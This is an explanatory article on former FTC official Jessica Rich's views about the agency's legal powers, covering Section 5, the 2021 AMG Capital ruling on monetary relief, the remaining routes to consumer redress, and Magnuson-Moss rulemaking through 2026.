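# Jessica Rich on the FTC's legal powers after AMG Capital: money, rulemaking and the limits of Section 5

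## The FTC's powers and Rich's case for more, before April 2021

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that protects consumers and promotes competition. Its main consumer protection law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Congress wrote Section 5 long before the internet, and it has no specific provisions on personal data or software. But the FTC has used it since the 1990s against retailers, data brokers, app makers and most of the large technology companies. Jessica Rich, a lawyer who spent 26 years at the agency, built much of that program. Since leaving in 2017, she has argued that Section 5 is flexible but has too many gaps to substitute for a privacy law, and that only Congress can fill them.

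Rich joined the FTC in 1991 and worked first on investment fraud. In the late 1990s she became the first manager of its privacy program, as she told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Jessica Rich* (2023). FTC chairwoman Edith Ramirez appointed her director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection on June 17, 2013, according to her FTC biography. The bureau had about 450 staff and covered fraud, false advertising and privacy. The Benton Institute commentary *In Jessica Rich, FTC loses cornerstone of privacy program*, from around the time she left, credits her with driving the FTC's rise as the country's main technology regulator.

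She went on to lead advocacy at Consumer Reports, the nonprofit that tests products, and then worked as a consultant. One client was Privacy for America, a business coalition drafting a framework for a federal privacy law, according to Kelley Drye's *Jessica Rich and Laura Riposo VanDruff, Two Former Senior FTC Officials, Join*. Georgetown University's law school made her a fellow in February 2020, and in September 2021 she joined Kelley Drye, a law firm that advises companies on FTC law and defends them in the agency's investigations and lawsuits. She has probably left since, because Kelley Drye's *Federal Trade Commission* (2023), a web page that the firm was still updating in mid-2026, does not list her among its former FTC officials. Her present post is unclear. She made her pre-April 2021 arguments before she joined the firm, but some of them while she was a consultant.

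### What Section 5 forbids

A practice is illegal under Section 5 if it is deceptive or unfair. To prove deception, the FTC must show a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Suppose a shop sells a coat as waterproof, but it soaks through in ordinary rain. The claim is material because people choose the coat because of it, and a reasonable shopper would believe it. The FTC can prove deception without showing that any customer was actually harmed.

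Unfairness has a different test, which Congress put into the statute in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A gym that keeps charging members' cards after they cancel would meet all three conditions, because the members lose money, they have already done what they could to prevent it, and nobody else gains anything that would justify the charge.

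A gym's conduct can be unfair even if the gym never lied, so unfairness is a more useful test than deception for conduct that companies never mention to their customers. Rich told Congress that many of the FTC's data cases rest on unfairness, contrary to a common belief that the agency avoided it until recently. But unfairness requires an injury, and lawyers have argued for decades about which privacy losses count.

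Even when it wins a case, the FTC generally cannot obtain a civil penalty, a fine paid to the government, for a first violation of Section 5 alone. The financial threat to a first offender has therefore mostly been redress, which is money returned to harmed consumers. How quickly the FTC could get redress, and before 2021 whether it was worth seeking at all, depended heavily on where it brought the case.

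### Two routes for a case, and the rise of Section 13(b)

In the older, administrative route, the FTC files a complaint that an administrative law judge hears inside the agency. If the case succeeds, the commission orders the company to stop, but that order does not return any money. To obtain redress, the FTC must bring a second case in federal court under Section 19 of the FTC Act and meet further conditions.

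*Statement of Jessica L. Rich* (Rich, 2021), her testimony to a House subcommittee on February 4 of that year, gives two examples of how long this takes. In a case against Figgie International, the FTC could not send money to consumers until twelve years after it filed its complaint and eight years after it issued its order. In a case against Telebrands, which sold a bogus weight-loss belt called the Ab Force, the wait was eight years, and would have been longer without a settlement in the second stage. Rich chose these cases while advocating change, so they don't establish an average. The delay arises because the agency has to litigate twice, and in the meantime a fraudster can spend the money and victims can move away.

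The FTC's other route is to sue directly in federal court. In 1973 Congress added Section 13(b) to the FTC Act, which allows the agency "in proper cases" to ask a federal judge for a permanent injunction, an order to stop the illegal conduct for good. The provision does not expressly mention refunds. Courts reasoned that a judge who can issue an injunction can also use general equitable authority, the traditional power of courts to order fair remedies, to make a defendant give money back. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took this view in *FTC v. H.N. Singer* in 1982, and for almost four decades every appeals court that considered the question agreed. Section 13(b) became the FTC's main tool for redress because it was the only provision of the Act that let the agency seek an injunction and refunds in one lawsuit even when the defendant had not broken an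 existing rule.

Rich put the sums at more than $11 billion over the previous five years. She also said that the FTC's Section 13(b) authority had helped several agencies obtain up to $11 billion for Volkswagen owners, whom the company had deceived about its cars' emissions. That settlement dates from June 2016, within the same five years, so a single case against a large, solvent manufacturer probably accounts for much of the total. The great majority of Section 13(b) cases instead involved what she called hardcore fraud, such as fake income schemes and bogus cures, where the defendants have less money and more reason to hide it. The argument for acting quickly is strongest there, even if the amounts are far smaller.

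By early 2021 the courts no longer agreed that Section 13(b) authorized refunds. The Third and Seventh Circuits had ruled that it did not, and the Supreme Court was considering the question in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, which it decided against the agency that April.

### What Rich asked Congress for

Rich had set out the privacy half of her case eighteen months earlier, in an August 2019 *New York Times* op-ed, "Give the FTC Some Teeth to Guard Our Privacy". The FTC had just imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook, but the amount had not satisfied critics. Three privacy scholars described the reaction in an essay published that month by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS). Two dissenting commissioners and others objected that the settlement left Facebook's business model unchanged, and some advocates wanted Congress to give responsibility for privacy to a new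 agency. The scholars thought the FTC was still the right body to protect privacy. Rich agreed, provided that Congress gave it more legal authority and more staff.

Her central complaint was that the FTC can only correct companies one at a time. Manatt's *Help the FTC Help Consumers, Op-Ed Urges*, a law firm's summary of the piece, quotes her as saying the agency "can't set normative privacy standards that all companies must follow". It cannot, for example, require every company to post a privacy policy, limit the data it keeps or give people a choice about how it uses their data. The FTC may win such terms from one company after proving specific, harmful misconduct, but the company's competitors carry on as before.

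She also wanted civil penalties for first violations. The FTC could seek the Facebook penalty only because the company had broken an earlier FTC order, and a company with no such history would have faced no fine for the same conduct. Redress is a poor substitute in privacy cases because it is hard to put a dollar value on what a person loses when an app sells a record of where they have been. Rich later told Congress that penalties are often the better remedy for that reason. The op-ed also called for about 100 new staff and pointed to industries partly or wholly outside the FTC's reach, including telecommunications companies, banks and nonprofits.

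The February 2021 testimony dealt with the other half, fraud, where losses are usually sums of money and redress works well. Rich asked Congress to restore the powers the courts were taking away. She spent little time on what the 1973 Congress had meant by "injunction". She pointed out that the legal dispute was about wording and legislative history, and that nobody was arguing that wrongdoers deserved to keep the money. Whatever the answer, she said, "Congress in 2021 can fix this problem." She added that Section 13(b) had safeguards, because the FTC had to prove its case and a judge had to approve any refund. This is a persuasive policy argument, but it gave the Supreme Court no reason to read the existing text her way, and she did not claim that it did.

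She considered the alternatives and found each worse. The FTC can seek an injunction and redress together when a defendant has broken one of its rules, but many fraud cases involve no rule, including the ones against Volkswagen and DeVry University, a for-profit school. The agency could write more rules, but she noted that two earlier ones, on credit practices and used cars, had each taken nine years, and that trying to list every form of deception in advance would revive complaints of overreach from the 1970s. Even so, she advised the FTC to consider rules against "clear, discrete, and recurring forms of deception" if Congress did nothing, and gave the example of businesses that falsely claim a link to the government.

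In December 2020 Congress acted quickly on a narrow problem by letting the FTC seek civil penalties for scams related to COVID-19, a power that was due to expire with the public health emergency. By the start of February 2021 consumers had sent the agency 338,060 complaints related to the pandemic and reported losses of almost $320 million. In testimony that spring, the FTC made the same broader request as Rich, asking Congress to affirm its authority to return money under Section 13(b).

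Her testimony discussed privacy only briefly, and her argument there was more speculative. Surveys showed that many Americans had refused to use contact-tracing apps, largely because of privacy worries, and Rich suggested that a baseline privacy law could have raised their trust. She may be right, but the surveys asked people why they refused and did not test whether a law would have changed their minds.

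### Reforms that needed no new law

In March 2021, while the Supreme Court's decision was still pending, Rich proposed five reforms that the FTC could make without new legislation. In *Five reforms the FTC can undertake now to strengthen the agency*, an article for the Brookings Institution, she also warned that the agency's power to return money was under threat and that it still lacked resources and a strong privacy law.

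Rich's most ambitious proposal was a Bureau of Data Protection. A division of 40 to 50 people inside the Bureau of Consumer Protection did most of the FTC's privacy and security work. The 100 new staff she had asked for in 2019 would have roughly tripled its size. The Bureau of Competition, which handles antitrust, also dealt with consumer data, but the two mostly worked separately. Rich proposed moving staff from both into a new bureau that would enforce privacy and security law and handle questions involving both privacy and competition, such as a merger that combines two large stores of personal data. Another example is a browser maker's decision to block third-party cookies, the small files that let outside companies follow people from site to site. Blocking them protects users' privacy but may also hurt rival advertisers. The bureau would also cover the use of data for fraud, racial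 profiling and discrimination.

She expected that staff from both sides would then work on every data case from the start, the FTC would look more like Europe's data protection authorities, and the bureau would be the obvious place to investigate the big platforms. The congressional appropriations committees would still have to approve the reorganization, and moving people between offices would not change what the FTC had to prove in court. Rich wrote that the bureau would need more legal authority and more money to reach its potential.

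Her other large proposal was a new policy statement on consumer harm. The FTC's fullest account of harm was in its 1980 Unfairness Policy Statement, which she called durable but "woefully outdated" on the subject. It predates smartphones, social networks and algorithmic decision-making, and it deals mostly with economic loss. Under that statement, emotional impact and other subjective harms do not ordinarily make a practice unfair, although they might in extreme cases where there is tangible injury. Yet over the previous two decades the FTC had brought cases over harms that are hard to value in money. It had acted against companies that spied on people through rented computers and smart TVs, against the posting of women's nude photos without their permission, and against poor security for genetic data. Staff had discussed such harms in informal reports, but the commission had never addressed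 them in an official statement.

Rich wanted the new document to collect these cases and to separate two roles of harm that people often confuse. In an unfairness case, harm is part of the legal test, and the FTC loses if it cannot prove harm. In other cases, harm may only help the agency decide which ones to pursue. A company that read the document would know which role harm played in its own case.

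It is unclear how much weight such a policy statement would carry in court. Rich wrote that the FTC had plenty of precedent to draw on, but nearly all of its privacy cases ended in settlements, which, as she acknowledged two years later, leaves many of the legal theories behind them untested. The FTC could use a statement to tell companies what it believes, but the statement could not bind a judge who reads the 1994 statute more narrowly.

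The three smaller proposals concerned how the FTC works. Rich wanted the Bureau of Economics, with its roughly 100 economists and research assistants, to spend less time on routine fraud cases and more on expert testimony, which the agency was buying from outside at great cost. She wanted to expand Every Community, a project from her time as director, which had found that Black and Latino communities suffered more fraud than white communities but reported less of it. And she suggested a public workshop on the two disputes that had blocked a federal privacy law for years: whether it should override state laws, and whether individuals should be able to sue under it.

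The FTC does not appear to have created the data bureau. Rich wanted to move privacy work out of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, but that office still seems to do it. *'We're not trying to remake the economy'*, The Record's profile of the office's director, Chris Mufarrige, describes how he has reshaped the agency's approach to privacy. IAPP (2026), the association of privacy professionals, reported that he was still speaking for the FTC in 2026 on a privacy settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group. It is unclear whether the agency took up the three smaller ideas.

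There is little sign of the harm statement Rich proposed either. When she explained privacy injury to Congress in March 2023, she relied on the 1980 statement, which she noted courts still cited. The FTC has continued to write policy statements on individual practices. In August 2026 it proposed one on personalized pricing, the use of people's data to set the prices they see, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Two weeks later, Johnson (2026) reported in *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach* that the commission had voted unanimously to withdraw a Biden-era statement that had required health and fitness apps to follow federal rules on reporting data breaches. The commission could have withdrawn a harm statement in the same way.

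## The 2021 AMG Capital ruling and the other ways to recover money

The Supreme Court case arose from payday loans, which are small, short-term loans at high interest. Scott Tucker, a racing driver, controlled several companies that made these loans online and misled customers about the terms. The companies disclosed only in the fine print that loans renewed automatically unless the borrower opted out, so someone who borrowed $300 and didn't opt out could end up paying $975, according to the ABA Journal's *Ruling in payday loan case, Supreme Court curbs ability of FTC*. Courthouse News reported that there were about 4.5 million victims and that Tucker was sentenced in 2018 to 16 years in prison for fraud and other crimes.

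The FTC had sued him under Section 13(b). In 2016 a federal judge in Nevada ordered him to pay $1.27 billion in restitution, which repays victims, and disgorgement, which takes away a wrongdoer's profits. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order. On April 22, 2021, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it because Section 13(b) did not allow the FTC to seek such payments or the judge to order them.

### The Court's reasoning

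Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the opinion, began his analysis with the words "permanent injunction" in Section 13(b). An injunction controls future conduct, while a refund makes up for past conduct. The rest of the section also concerns the present and future, since it lets the FTC sue when it has reason to believe that someone "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Breyer thought Congress mainly wanted the agency to be able to stop harmful conduct while its own administrative case went ahead. He wrote that finding a power to order refunds in a brief reference to permanent injunctions would allow a "small statutory tail to wag a very large dog", a line quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

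His other main argument came from Section 19, which Congress passed two years after Section 13(b) and which expressly allows refunds under certain conditions. Congress would have had little reason to set those conditions if the FTC could already get the same money under Section 13(b) without meeting them. This is the harder of the two arguments to answer. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Court said little about whether an order to repay money can itself be a kind of injunction, as a dissenting judge in the Seventh Circuit had argued.

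The FTC relied on two Supreme Court decisions, from 1946 and 1960, that had let judges award money under statutes that mentioned only injunctions. According to the official summary of *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Court replied that these cases set no universal rule and that the structure of a statute can limit a judge's powers. The agency also pointed out that Congress had amended the FTC Act in 1994 and 2006 without correcting the appeals courts. Breyer answered that the amendments dealt with unrelated matters, such as where the FTC could sue. Finally, the FTC argued that the other routes to redress were too weak, which was also the core of Rich's testimony that February. The Court said that the FTC should take this argument to Congress.

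The FTC can still use Section 13(b) to get an injunction. But within weeks of the ruling, it lost the prospect of recovering money in many of its pending cases. Kelley Drye's *Post-AMG Scorecard*, a table of these cases up to late 2021, records that the trial court in Tucker's case withdrew the award that September. Six days after the ruling, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order preserving the assets of another defendant, Cardiff. The online lender LendingClub and the FTC agreed that settlement talks would be more "fruitful" now that the demand for money was gone, and they settled within weeks.

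### The routes that remain

The FTC's most direct route to redress applies when a company has broken one of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. Section 19, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, then lets the agency go straight to court for refunds, damages or the cancellation of contracts, but not punitive damages. The agency does not have to show that the company was dishonest. It can also ask the judge to freeze the company's assets early on, and a judge ordered such a freeze in September 2021 in a case against a defendant named Noland. The FTC generally has three years to sue, and a rule must cover the conduct. The National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) mentions rules on telemarketing, "Made in USA" labels, and reviews and testimonials.

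If the company broke no rule, the FTC has to win an administrative order and then file a second case under Section 19. The company can first appeal the order through the federal courts, which may take years. In the second case, the agency must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". A company that believed its own false claim might therefore keep the money.

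This route does have some advantages for the FTC. The court must usually accept the facts the agency found in the administrative case. And if the FTC began that case within three years of the conduct, it has another year to sue after the order becomes final, however long the appeals took. In August 2021 the FTC asked a court to pause or dismiss its case against FleetCor, a fuel card company, so it could take this route. FleetCor objected that the agency was moving the dispute to a forum where the commissioners themselves would decide it.

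The FTC can also seek civil penalties from a company that breaks a rule if the company knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and against the rule. The U.S. Code (2018) requires the judge who sets the amount to consider the company's culpability, its history, its ability to pay and the effect on its business. Penalties can deter misconduct, but they do not compensate the people harmed.

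The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation (*Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). The eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, still showed that figure in July 2026. Agencies normally raise their maximums for inflation every January, but the Federal Maritime Commission (2026), which regulates ocean shipping, said it was keeping its 2025 amounts because the White House budget office had provided no adjustment for 2026. The FTC's maximum has probably stayed the same for that reason. Some other laws set much lower limits, such as $4,983 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers credit reports and background checks.

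Even without a rule, the FTC can seek penalties of the same size for conduct that it has already found illegal in a contested administrative case. It sends companies a notice of penalty offenses, which lists such conduct, and can then sue those that engage in it anyway. The FTC now lists five recent notices, although the law firm Cooley, writing in *AMG v. FTC* the week after the ruling, thought the agency was unlikely to revive this power. The notices cover unsupported product claims, endorsements, money-making offers, education and the misuse of information collected in confidence.

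The FTC must prove that the company actually knew its conduct was unlawful, which a notice helps to show. But a company that was not part of the earlier case can make the FTC prove the facts again and can ask the judge to review the FTC's legal conclusion. Settlements do not count as earlier decisions, so this power is much less useful for privacy, where the FTC has nearly always settled.

Finally, the FTC can seek both redress and penalties under several narrower laws, because Congress told it to treat violations of them like rule violations. These laws include the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which regulates online subscriptions that renew automatically. After the ruling, the FTC turned to ROSCA in two pending cases. In September 2021 a judge restored an award of more than $5 million against Credit Bureau Center, a credit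 monitoring company, although the defendants appealed. In the Cardiff case, however, the judge refused any money because the agency had calculated its claim only under Section 13(b) and had switched laws too late. The FTC can avoid that mistake in new cases by using ROSCA from the start, but only against companies that sell subscriptions.

The FTC also works with state attorneys general, who can seek money under their own laws while the agency seeks an injunction. In May 2021, the FTC and six states sued the internet provider Frontier. The judge dismissed the claims of five states but let California and the FTC continue. More recently, Family Dollar agreed to a $63 million settlement with the FTC and 17 states over deceptive pricing, as Gunn (2026) reported in *Family Dollar agrees to repay overcharged shoppers, offer discounts*. Shoppers will receive part of the money as discounts.

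### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company sells an AI product to 200,000 people for $30 each by making false claims about what the product can do. It takes in $6 million.

| Route | What the FTC would need | What it could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Section 13(b), before AMG Capital | Proof of deception | $6 million in refunds |
| Section 13(b), now | Proof of deception | No money, only an injunction |
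| Section 19, after a rule violation | A rule that the company broke | $6 million in refunds |
| Administrative order, then Section 19 | A final order and proof that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | $6 million in refunds, probably years later |
| Civil penalties for a rule violation | A rule that the company broke, and actual or implied knowledge | Up to $53,088 per violation, paid to the government |
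| Notice of penalty offenses | An earlier contested decision on the same conduct, and actual knowledge | Up to $53,088 per violation, paid to the government |
| A specific law such as ROSCA | A violation of that law | $6 million in refunds, and penalties if the company had the required knowledge |

The buyers lost the same $30 in every row, but their chance of getting it back depends on details that may have nothing to do with why they bought the product. If the company also posted fake customer reviews, the FTC could use its rule on reviews. If it hid the terms of a renewing subscription, the agency could use ROSCA. But if it lied about the product's accuracy in an ordinary advertisement and charged people once, it may have broken no specific rule or law. The FTC would then have only the slow administrative route to refunds.

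The penalties are much harder to predict. If a judge counted each sale as a violation, the maximum would be about $10.6 billion. If the judge instead treated the false advertising as one continuing violation lasting 100 days, each day would count separately, and the maximum would be about $5.3 million. The actual penalty would probably be far below the larger figure, since the judge has to consider what the company can afford.

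### Rich on rules and penalties

Rich thought that losing the power to recover money under Section 13(b) had changed how the FTC worked. In a February 2023 post for Kelley Drye, *Is the FTC a “Regulator”?*, she wrote that the agency had always called itself a law enforcer but was writing many more rules under its chair, Lina Khan. One reason, she said, was that the FTC's majority believed individual cases had not protected the public well enough. The other was that after AMG Capital the agency was alleging rule violations "wherever possible" because these could still bring in money.

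As the hypothetical company shows, a new rule is valuable to the FTC even if it bans only what Section 5 already forbids. Once a rule covers a false claim, the agency can seek refunds in a single case and penalties for a first violation. It is less clear how much of the new rulemaking was due to the ruling, because Khan's majority wanted broader rules anyway. The ruling better explains the appeal of uncontroversial rules against plain fraud than the FTC's attempt to regulate commercial surveillance, where many of the injuries are not financial.

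Rules also let the FTC seek penalties. Rich told Congress in March 2023 that penalties are often a better remedy than refunds in privacy cases. Restoring Section 13(b) would help somewhat, because a judge could make a company give up what it earned from selling people's data without deciding what each person had lost. But the company would lose only its profit, and only if the FTC caught it. For privacy, the power to fine first offenders may therefore matter more than the Section 13(b) power the Supreme Court took away.

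### Recoveries before and after

The FTC put its Section 13(b) refunds for the five years before the ruling at $11.2 billion, in line with Rich's figure. In the five years after it, the agency returned $2 billion, according to *Cantwell-Led Bill Would Restore FTC Authority to Return Billions to Consumers*, a 2026 Senate Commerce Committee press release from Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. That is a drop of about 82 percent.

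The ruling almost certainly reduced refunds, but these totals don't show by how much. The Volkswagen case probably accounts for a large share of the earlier total, and the FTC might not have had another case that large even with its old powers. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, also gave a very different figure at a hearing in April 2026, crediting the agency with returning $3.2 billion in a single year. He and Cantwell may have been counting different things, such as money companies had agreed to pay versus money consumers had received.

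According to Cantwell's release, consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from $5.8 billion in 2021. The figures don't show that the ruling caused the increase, but they do mean that the FTC lost its main tool for refunds just as demand for refunds was growing.

### Attempts to restore the power

Two days before the ruling, Representative Tony Cárdenas introduced H.R. 2668, the Consumer Protection and Recovery Act, to add refunds and disgorgement to Section 13(b). It would also have let the FTC sue over conduct up to ten years old and would have applied to cases already in court. The House passed it in 2021, but it did not become law.

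Business groups wanted a narrower bill. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, proposed that the FTC should also have to meet Section 19's "dishonest or fraudulent" test to recover money under Section 13(b). Citeline's *Sharper Cut May Be Needed For Legislation Restoring FTC's Monetary Relief Authority*, from a trade publication for the health products industry, pointed out that H.R. 2668 would cover companies that had not meant to mislead anyone. Others objected to the ten-year period, and some commentators thought applying the new remedy to pending cases might violate the constitutional right to due process. Cooley described a long-standing complaint among lawyers that the FTC judged companies' old practices, often ones they had since abandoned, by current standards.

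Several witnesses at a House hearing in 2021 answered that the agency needed to be able to recover money without proving dishonesty. Their argument is strong where a company made a plainly false claim. If a cream does not remove wrinkles, the seller's sincere belief that it does is a reason not to fine the seller, but a poor reason to let it keep the buyers' money. The Chamber's test makes more sense where the FTC relies on a new theory of unfairness, as it often has in privacy cases, because a company may have had no way of knowing that its conduct was illegal. Congress could apply the test only to such cases, but H.R. 2668 did not make that distinction.

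Cantwell introduced a Senate bill in May 2022, and her 2026 version was the third, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats introduce bill to restore FTC's 13(b) authority* (2026). The 2026 bill, S. 4311, would let the FTC recover money for both past and current conduct, in antitrust and consumer protection cases. It keeps the ten-year period. But it would subtract any refunds from the profits a company has to give up, so the company would not pay the same money twice, according to PolicyRisk's *Consumer Protection Remedies Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Consumer Protection Remedies Act of 2026* (2026), lists Cantwell and five other sponsors, none of them Republican.

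The FTC's Republican leaders nevertheless want the power back. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on April 15, 2026, Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that he had been "imploring the Senate and the House to do this" since his confirmation hearing in 2023. Commissioner Mark Meador called it "one of the highest returns on investment Congress could make". *FTC Oversight Hearing* (VanDruff and Cahill, 2026) reports that Meador cited a recent case over intimate images distributed without consent. The FTC won an injunction, but it could not get what Meador said would have been millions of dollars for the victims. Cruz spoke instead about reforming FTC orders that bind companies for decades.

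S. 4311 had not moved past introduction by mid-June. On July 30 three House Democrats reintroduced the Consumer Protection and Recovery Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Menendez, Clarke Reintroduce Legislation to Restore FTC Authority* (2026). Neither bill appears to have advanced since. Congress took almost four years to restore a similar power of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, after the Supreme Court limited it. By December 2026, more than five and a half years after the AMG Capital ruling, Congress had not restored the FTC's power.

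## Magnuson-Moss and the commercial surveillance rulemaking, 2021 to 2026

While Congress debated, the FTC could write new rules on its own. Section 18 of the FTC Act lets the agency define unfair or deceptive practices in a binding rule, which it can enforce with refunds and penalties. The FTC had barely used this power since the early 1980s. In March 2021 it formed a task force to identify possible rules, and in December Khan announced plans for several at once, including one on "surveillance-based business models".

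In a January 2022 post for her firm, Kelley Drye, titled *The FTC's Magnuson-Moss Rulemaking Process*, Rich set out the procedure and argued that it was still slow and risky for broad rules, though it might suit simple ones. The firm had an interest in the subject because its clients would have had to follow any new rules, but most of the obstacles she described come directly from the statute.

### From advance notice to court review

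If the FTC wants to stop apps from secretly selling records of where their users go, it first publishes an advance notice describing the problem, its aims and the options it is considering. It sends the notice to its oversight committees in Congress and takes public comments.

If the FTC decides to proceed, it publishes a proposed rule with the exact text, its reasons and a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. By then it must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, either because it has issued orders against companies for it or because other evidence shows that it is widespread. The FTC must send the proposal to the congressional committees 30 days before publication. After publication, the public comments again.

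Anyone with an interest can also ask for a hearing. If participants disagree about important facts, the FTC must let them submit rebuttals and cross-examine witnesses. For example, an app company could question an economist who estimated how much the sales hurt users. A presiding officer then makes recommendations based on the evidence.

When it issues a final rule, the FTC must explain how prevalent the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive and how the rule will affect the economy. It must also publish a final analysis of costs and benefits. Opponents have 60 days to challenge the rule in a federal appeals court. The court can strike the rule down if substantial evidence does not support it, or if the FTC limited cross-examination so much that important facts never came out. Most other agencies follow the simpler Administrative Procedure Act (APA), under which they publish a proposal,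 take comments and explain the final rule.

Rich's central point was that even after all this, a rule does not let the FTC ban conduct that was legal before. The agency has to show that each practice it wants to regulate is already unfair or deceptive, and that it is prevalent. The FTC might be able to show this for the secret sale of location records, but it would find it harder to justify requiring every app to let users delete their records. In her March 2023 testimony, Rich asked whether failing to offer deletion is, "without more, deceptive or unfair". Companies often accept such duties in settlements, but those terms do not bind anyone else.

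A rule can go slightly further than this suggests. Walters (2022), in *Reassessing the Mythology of Magnuson-Moss*, points out that Section 18 also allows requirements meant to prevent unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC could perhaps require deletion if it tied the requirement closely enough to a practice it had shown to be illegal. In 1979 a federal appeals court rejected a rule on vocational schools because it lacked such a tie. The FTC had evidence that some schools used unfair or deceptive methods to enroll students, but its rule made refunds easier for all students.

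### Why the steps exist and which ones the FTC could remove

Rich told Congress that lawmakers had made the procedure difficult on purpose, because they thought the FTC had overreached in the 1970s. Her main example was a proposal to restrict television advertising aimed at children. It provoked a campaign by business groups and a *Washington Post* editorial that accused the agency of becoming a "great national nanny".

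Walters, who wrote an early version of his article while clerking for FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, disputes this history and cites a 2021 post that Rich co-wrote as an example of the mistake. The hearings and cross-examination date from the Magnuson-Moss Act of January 1975, more than three years before the children's advertising proposal. Supporters of a stronger FTC wrote that law to confirm the agency's power to make rules. After the backlash, Congress added the requirements for advance notice, cost-benefit analyses and early copies for its committees in 1980. In 1994 it added the requirement that the FTC have reason to believe a practice is prevalent.

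Walters is right about the dates, and Rich's post wrongly placed most of the steps in 1980. But the FTC has to follow each step regardless of why Congress added it.

The FTC could remove only the steps it had imposed on itself, and in July 2021 it voted 3–2 to do so. Its staff no longer had to write a report on the evidence or give the public at least 60 days to comment on it. By Walters's count, the old process had given the public eight chances to take part, four of which the statute required. The FTC also let its chair, rather than its chief administrative law judge, choose who would preside at hearings. The two Republican commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, dissented, fearing "a sweeping campaign to replace the free market system" with the commission's own views.

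Rich accepted that these changes would save some time. But only Congress could remove the advance notice, the hearings, the cost-benefit analyses or the need to show that a practice is prevalent and illegal.

### How long a rule takes

Rich relied on figures from Jeffrey Lubbers, a law professor. Lubbers (2015), in *It’s Time to Remove the “Mossified” Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, found that the seven new rules the FTC had issued under Magnuson-Moss took 5.57 years on average, compared with 287 days for twelve rules that Congress had told it to write under the APA. One of the twelve, a revision of the telemarketing rule, drew 64,000 comments and still took just under a year. The FTC also dropped six Magnuson-Moss proceedings after an average of more than eight years.

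Walters thinks the comparison is unfair because when Congress orders the FTC to write a rule, it has already decided much of what the rule should do and often sets a deadline. Across the government, significant rules took about four years on average. He also divided six of Lubbers's seven rules by date. The three the FTC finished before Ronald Reagan became president took an average of 2.84 years, and the three it finished in the 1980s took 8.28. Reagan's first FTC chairman opposed rulemaking, and staff time spent on it fell from 89 work-years in 1976 to 12 in 1988.

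This division is less convincing than it looks. The FTC proposed all six rules between 1974 and 1977, so only the quick ones could have been ready when Reagan took office in January 1981. The three slow ones had each been under way for at least five years by then, and his appointees could not have caused that part of the delay. Two of the three quick rules, on vocational schools and eyeglasses, also ran into trouble in court. An appeals court sent most of the eyeglasses rule back because a Supreme Court decision had changed the circumstances.

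Even so, the procedure probably does not explain the whole gap Lubbers found. Some of the delay came from steps the FTC chose to add. In one proceeding, the agency spent more than a year hearing oral presentations that the statute did not require.

### The August 2022 advance notice

The FTC voted 3–2 in August 2022 to begin its most ambitious rulemaking in decades. Its notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), listed 95 questions about how companies collect, use and protect people's data, but contained no rule text. The agency received more than 11,000 comments.

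In many of its questions, the FTC sought evidence that it would need later. It asked which practices were most common in which industries, which harms consumers could not easily notice or measure, and how it could prove those harms. On automated decisions, it asked how often algorithms make mistakes and whether companies should have to take specific steps to prevent them. It also asked how common algorithmic discrimination by race, sex or age was, and whether it could use its unfairness power to ban such discrimination. The last question was difficult because Section 5 does not mention discrimination, so the FTC would have had to show that a biased hiring or lending system met the ordinary test for unfairness.

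The three Democrats, Khan, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, voted for the notice. Their side had argued since 2021 that rules backed by penalties would deter a whole industry better than separate lawsuits. In its plan for 2022, quoted in Privacy In Focus' *An Avalanche of Rulemakings* (2022), the FTC said it wanted to ensure "that algorithmic decision-making does not result in unlawful discrimination". President Biden and a group of senators had urged the agency to act on data collection, and it had been asking Congress for a privacy law for two decades without success. According to Rich, all three Democrats said or implied that they would back away from the rule if Congress passed a privacy law.

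Phillips and Wilson voted no. Wilson supported stronger federal privacy law and had said in early 2021 that she was open to a privacy rule, but she now thought Congress should write the requirements. Both sides said they would prefer a statute but disagreed about whether the FTC should go ahead without one.

### Rich's objections

Rich told Congress in March 2023 that the obstacles to the rule were "enormous". The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill Congress had considered in 2022, would have regulated dozens of practices. To write an equally broad rule, the FTC would have to prove that each one was both prevalent and unfair or deceptive. It would also have to review thousands of comments twice and hold hearings with many companies and advocates.

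This was her strongest objection, but it applies to a broad rule, not to every privacy rule. The FTC could have started with a data security rule. It had brought many cases over poor security, and in 2015 a federal appeals court had upheld its power to treat lax security as unfair.

She also thought companies would probably sue over any final rule. Several commenters had already invoked the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. Walters had earlier answered a version of this argument by saying that Congress gave that permission in 1975, when it expressly allowed the FTC to write rules for most of the economy. This is a good defense of the FTC's general power to make rules, but a court could still doubt that Congress meant the agency to use it to write a national privacy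 code.

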